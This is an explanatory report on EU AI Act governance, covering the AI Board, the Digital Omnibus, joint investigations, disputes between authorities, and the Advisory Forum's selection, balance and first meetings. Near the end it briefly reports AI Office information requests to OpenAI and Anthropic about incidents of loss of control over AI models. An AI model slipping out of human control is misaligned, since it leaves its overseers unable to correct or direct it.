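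The Board has been more active on regulatory sandboxes, which have their own sub-group. It exchanged examples of good practice in March 2026 and heard about national experience again in November. But the EU's legislators gave countries another year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one sandbox running. Countries may set one up jointly, and the Commission may provide technical support. The AI Office can now open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, and must coordinate with the national authorities through the Board.

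### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Office alone now supervises certain systems, such as chatbots built on their maker's own model, which leaves fewer cases in which national authorities could disagree. Such a chatbot has one supervisor even if people use it across the EU, and that supervisor also oversees the model behind it. National authorities still supervise most other systems.

The two levels remain dependent on each other. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and impose fines, but it has no local offices or police. National authorities must help it, and the law sets out when the office has to keep them informed:

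| Situation | AI Office | National authority |
|---|---|---|
| Request to a company for information | Sends a copy to the authority in the company's country | Receives the copy |
| Inspection | Informs that authority beforehand | Helps if the company obstructs, with the police if necessary |
| Serious incident with a high-risk system | Receives the provider's report and passes on relevant information | Receives the information |
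| Plan to restrict or withdraw a system | Notifies the authority for that market first | May be consulted |
| Infringement suspected by a national authority | Replies within four months | Sends a reasoned request |

The last procedure may be difficult for countries that are behind schedule, because a national authority has to send its request through the country's single point of contact, and the AI Office replies through it too. Another provision lets authorities send requests and does not mention the contact point, so the AI Office could perhaps accept them directly. The request must name the company, describe the facts and explain which rules it may have broken. The AI Office must take utmost account of the request but may decline to act if it gives reasons.

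### Joint investigations

National authorities can work with the AI Office on an investigation in two ways. First, the AI Office may ask a national authority to inspect a company or gather facts on its behalf for one of the AI Office's own cases. The national authority uses its powers under national law, while the AI Office remains responsible for the case and takes the final decision.

The second applies to high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. Article 74(11) of the AI Act allows market surveillance authorities and the Commission to propose joint activities, including investigations, for specific categories of such systems. The authorities can carry these out with each other or with the Commission as well, and the AI Office must provide coordination support. Suppose authorities in Spain and Poland both suspect that recruitment software discriminates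 against older applicants. They could divide the technical tests and compare results, and the market surveillance sub-group would be a natural place to find other countries with the same problem.

Under Article 74(11), the authorities keep their separate powers and can reach different conclusions. The provision will have limited use before 2 December 2027, when the requirements for the first high-risk systems start to apply.

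### When authorities disagree

The Board and the ADCO can advise national authorities that disagree, but cannot overrule them. If the Spanish authority in this example ordered the recruitment software off the market and the Polish one found nothing wrong, the Board could discuss the case and issue an opinion or a recommendation, and the ADCO could recommend a common approach.

The Commission can settle some disagreements between national authorities, which the Board cannot do. Under Article 81 of the Act, if one authority restricts an AI system and another objects in time, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified. If it is, the other member states must also take appropriate action against the system, and if it is not, the first country must withdraw the restriction.

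This procedure applies only once a national authority has taken a measure, so it does not help when an authority lacks the staff to investigate or chooses not to. The Commission could take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply the Act, but that is slow and better suited to a persistent failure than to a single case. Differences in enforcement may matter more than differences in legislation. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concludes that enforcement now challenges the single market more than national rules do.

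## Selecting and supporting the Advisory Forum

Companies, researchers and civil society organisations have no seats on the AI Board. The Advisory Forum is their formal channel to the Board and the Commission, but the Commission appointed the Forum's members only on 1 June 2026, 22 months after the AI Act entered into force. By then the Board had met seven times.

### What Article 67 requires

The Commission chooses the Forum's members from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI. Under Article 67, they must include industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), civil society and academia. The membership must also balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, SMEs and other companies. The Article gives no figures for either balance.

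The Advisory Forum has five permanent members in addition to its appointed ones: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

Appointed members serve for two years. The Act allows an extension "by up to no more than four years", which could mean four more years or four in total. The European Commission treats the term as renewable once, so members can serve for four years at most.

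The members elect two co-chairs, whose terms are also two years and renewable once. The rules on balance apply to this choice too. Two people can represent the commercial and non-commercial sides, but not both SMEs and larger companies as well.

The Forum can set up sub-groups and invite outside experts as it sees fit, but Article 67 provides for it to give opinions only on request. Members can publish their own views, but these do not count as the Forum's advice.

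The Commission must consult the Forum on standardisation requests, which are its formal requests for new standards, and on common specifications. Article 40, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, lists the Forum among the "relevant stakeholders" that the Commission must consult alongside the Board. The European Commission's *Article 41* page shows that the Commission can adopt common specifications only if no suitable standard is available or expected within a reasonable period. The Commission does not have to follow the Forum's view on either the requests or the specifications.

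### From the call to the appointments

The Commission accepted applications from 17 July to 14 September 2025, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025). This gave applicants about eight weeks, mostly during the summer holidays.

The work is unpaid. Members are expected to attend meetings, join working groups and contribute in writing, according to *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum*, an article by CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy. A large company can give this work to its public affairs staff, but a small charity may have nobody to spare.

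The European Commission received more than 700 applications for what became 174 places, so roughly one applicant in four succeeded. The selection took eight and a half months from the application deadline. It was complicated by the Commission's wish to balance gender and geography and to include specialists in AI literacy, general-purpose models and the sectors that the Act covers. The Commission gave no reason for the delay in its announcement. Article 67 had applied since 2 August 2025, but it sets no deadline for the appointments, so the Commission did not miss a legal date.

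### The open letter of April 2026

In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, about the delay. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) coordinated the letter, whose signatories included Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC. The signatories had asked the AI Office several times about the timetable without getting enough information, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

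The signatories complained that the AI Office and the Board were discussing prohibited practices, the classification of high-risk systems and fundamental rights obligations mainly between themselves. Outsiders needed contacts in Brussels to contribute. They also needed a predictable timetable, because many civil society groups were short of money and had to plan their staff time.

In *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, also complained that the Commission had discussed the implications of the Digital Omnibus in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives, without robust consultation of civil society.

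Several important steps came before the Forum could have contributed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| 17 July 2025 | Applications to the Forum open |
| 14 September 2025 | Applications close |
| April 2026 | Open letter to the AI Office |
| 1 June 2026 | Commission announces the members |
| 10 June 2026 | Final code on marking AI-generated content |
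| 19 June 2026 | Forum's first meeting |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 16 November 2026 | Forum elects co-chairs and adopts rules |

Outsiders still had some say. Civil society organisations helped draft the code on AI-generated content, and the signatories welcomed the AI Office's ad hoc consultations, but objected that these are less predictable and less representative than a permanent body. That objection is strongest for the Digital Omnibus, which affected nearly everyone with an interest in the Act by postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. However, Article 67 does not oblige the Commission to consult the Forum on amendments, so the Commission might not have asked for its opinion even if the Forum had been set up earlier.

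The AI Office does not appear to have publicly answered the letter. The Commission announced the members about a month after EDRi publicised the letter. The letter may have hurried the decision, but the selection was probably well advanced by then.

### The standards request that came before the Forum

The Commission issued a standardisation request more than three weeks before it opened applications to the Forum. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It replaced a 2023 request based on the proposal for the Act rather than the final text.

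The preamble states that the Commission consulted the AI Board, the standards organisations and stakeholder organisations that receive EU funding. It adds that the decision does not affect the need to consult the Forum once it exists. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (January 2025) listed the same consultations but did not mention the Forum, so the Commission added this reservation later.

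The Commission has a reasonable legal defence for not consulting the Forum. Article 67 did not apply until 2 August 2025, and the Forum had no members to consult. But the article establishing the Board did not apply before then either, and the Board had started work early, so the Commission was able to consult it. The Commission could perhaps have prepared the Forum early as well.

The reservation has probably made little difference. The deadline for the standards was 31 August 2025, two weeks before applications to the Forum closed. The work ran late, and in October CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed it up. By the time the Forum first met, the standards organisations had been working on the requested subjects for about three years, so advice on which standards to request would have come too late to change much.

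The Forum may soon get another chance to be consulted, because the request expires on 28 February 2027 and the Commission must consult the Forum if it prepares a new one. The Commission may also need to make further requests, since the ten subjects do not cover general-purpose models or energy consumption, both of which Article 40 mentions.

As permanent members, CEN and CENELEC would then help advise the Commission on standardisation requests that they would also receive as standards organisations. They know better than most members how long a standard takes to write, but they also have an interest in what the Commission asks for and by when. The other members would be wise to treat their advice on deadlines with some care.

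### Is the membership balanced?

ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 representatives of registered non-profits among the 174 appointed members, or 21%, and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest. ECNL has an interest in the Forum's makeup, since it campaigns for a stronger civil society voice there and one of its staff, Karolina Iwanska, is a member.

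Non-profit registration is an imperfect way to measure the balance between commercial and non-commercial interests that Article 67 requires. A trade association can be a non-profit and still represent commercial interests, while university researchers would normally count as non-commercial even if ECNL's figure leaves them out. The Article lists academia separately from civil society but does not define "commercial" or "non-commercial" interests.

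Whether 36 is too few also depends on how one reads "balanced":

| Reading | Seats needed out of 174 | What ECNL's count shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for the five groups in Article 67 | About 35 for civil society | Roughly met, if all 36 non-profits are civil society |
| Equal shares for commercial and non-commercial interests | 87 for the non-commercial side | Not met by non-profits alone |

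A fifth of the seats is thus about what civil society would get if the five groups had equal shares. But three of those groups (industry, start-ups and SMEs) are commercial, so an equal split would give business 60% of the seats. This would be hard to reconcile with the Article's separate requirement to balance commercial and non-commercial interests.

An even split between commercial and non-commercial members would require 51 of the other 138 members, or 37%, to come from universities or other non-commercial bodies. That is possible, but ECNL's figure is not enough to establish whether it is the case. Including the five permanent members would change the shares only slightly.

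The Commission could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of members in each category, including the split between SMEs and larger companies. Its announcements give only the total and refer readers to the Register of Commission Expert Groups for the names. Anyone who uses that list to count members by category still has to decide how to classify a non-profit trade association or a research institute that depends on company funding.

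### The first two meetings

The Forum first met online on 19 June 2026. ECNL noted in July that the members still had to elect co-chairs and adopt rules of procedure, which they did at the second meeting on 16 November.

The AI Office probably had more influence during those five months than its task of "administrative support" suggests, because the Forum had nobody to speak for it between meetings. ECNL and its allies sent their recommendations for the rules of procedure to the Commission, although Article 67 leaves those rules to the Forum. They may have expected the Commission to write the first draft.

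Members could attend the second meeting in Brussels or online. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, they elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as co-chair representing non-commercial interests and Catarina Santos Nunes as co-chair representing commercial interests. Lázaro Cabrera is deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation that had signed the April letter. Santos Nunes is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI software for predicting business trends.

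Both co-chairs will serve for two years. If the members' two-year terms started with their appointment in June 2026, they will end about five months before the co-chairs' terms do. In that case, the Forum will need an early election in 2028 unless the Commission renews both co-chairs as members.

The AI Office opened the November meeting with presentations on its enforcement work, its support for innovation and recent technical developments, including AI incidents and the automation of AI research. It then presented possible subjects for the Forum's advice. Members could discuss either AI companions (chatbots that people use for company or emotional support) or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision). They talked in small groups and reported their main conclusions to the full meeting.

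The small groups made sense for a body of this size. If each of the 174 appointed members spoke for two minutes, one round of comments would take almost six hours.

The AI Office chose both subjects, as Article 67 allows. Uuk describes them as "possible advisory work streams", so the discussion was probably not yet a formal request for an opinion. Members also discussed the Forum's future work and may have suggested subjects of their own. A week later the AI Office invited the Scientific Panel's experts to propose topics. It could invite the Forum's members to do the same without a change to the law, since the Commission would only have to turn a good suggestion into a request.

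### Voting and sub-groups

The Commission says the new rules of procedure cover how the Forum works and takes decisions, but its account of the meeting does not include the text or details of how members vote. The AI Board based its 2024 rules partly on the Commission's standard rules for expert groups. The Forum is in the same register, so it may have done the same. If so, it may also decide by simple majority when it cannot reach consensus, as the Board does.

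The majority required would matter a good deal to the smaller groups. Suppose only the 174 appointed members vote and all 36 non-profits oppose a draft. To block it, the non-profits would need 51 other members to vote against or abstain if adoption requires a simple majority of the 174, but only 23 if it requires two-thirds.

A right to attach dissenting views could be just as useful. The Forum only gives advice, and the Commission would learn more from an opinion that shows which groups disagree and why than from one that gives only the view of a narrow majority.

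Much of the drafting will probably happen in sub-groups. Article 67 allows standing and temporary ones, and the Commission expects members to take an active part in them. Even if the Forum is balanced, its drafts could be one-sided if companies fill most of the places in a sub-group. This is a real risk when the work is unpaid and some members have far more staff than others. ECNL raised the composition of working groups as an open question in July. The Forum could address the risk by applying the balance requirement to each sub-group, or at least to the people who write the first draft.

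### Links with the AI Board

Article 65 allows representatives of the Forum to attend the Board's sub-groups, or particular sub-group meetings, as observers. Because this provision follows a sentence about the additional sub-groups that the Board may create, such as the one on standards, it probably does not cover the two standing sub-groups for national authorities. The usual rules for market surveillance groups would exclude outsiders from one of those two anyway.

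Observers from the Forum could speak but not vote. Under the European AI Board's 2024 rules, an observer who does not represent a public authority must declare any interest that could affect their independence, and the Board then decides whether there is a conflict. This could be awkward for the Forum's members, many of whom sit on it because they represent an interest.

The same rules let the Board or its sub-groups meet jointly with other expert groups and produce joint documents with them. The AI Office consults the chairs and decides whether to call a joint meeting. At a meeting on standards, national officials could hear from the companies that have to follow those standards and from organisations that represent the people affected. These arrangements may change in March 2027, when the Board starts working under new rules.

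The contacts the Commission has reported so far are introductory. On 16 November 2026, the Board's Chair, Jean Carberry, and the Scientific Panel's chair and vice-chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, spoke at the Forum's meeting. Two days later, Lázaro Cabrera and Ó hÉigeartaigh addressed the Board. The Commission described both exchanges as exploring "synergies" between the three bodies and announced no joint project.

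The Board can also ask the Forum for an opinion, which gives national governments a source of advice outside the Commission. This could be useful when they want a second view on the AI Office's plans. The request would probably still pass through the AI Office, since it is the Board's secretariat.

### The Forum's advice so far

The Forum does not appear to have published an opinion by early December 2026, and there is no public sign that the Commission or the Board has used its advice in a decision. This is not surprising, since the Forum had met only twice, most recently less than three weeks earlier. The Scientific Panel, appointed on the same day as the Forum, has moved faster. Its experts contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving loss of control over AI models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific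 panel holds second regular meeting*. But the panel is smaller, has a narrower field, and had urgent incidents to address.

Article 67 sets no date for the Forum's first annual report, which may not appear until mid-2027 if it covers a full year.

The Forum would be well suited to advise on the AI Office's draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain organisations must complete before they use a high-risk AI system. The AI Office drafted the template with input from FRA, one of the Forum's permanent members, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027, as Uuk reports. The Forum's members include both organisations that may have to fill in the template and groups that defend the people affected. They can all comment separately, but a joint opinion would show the AI Office where they agree. The AI Office would have to request one soon, because the Forum has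 not announced another meeting before the deadline.
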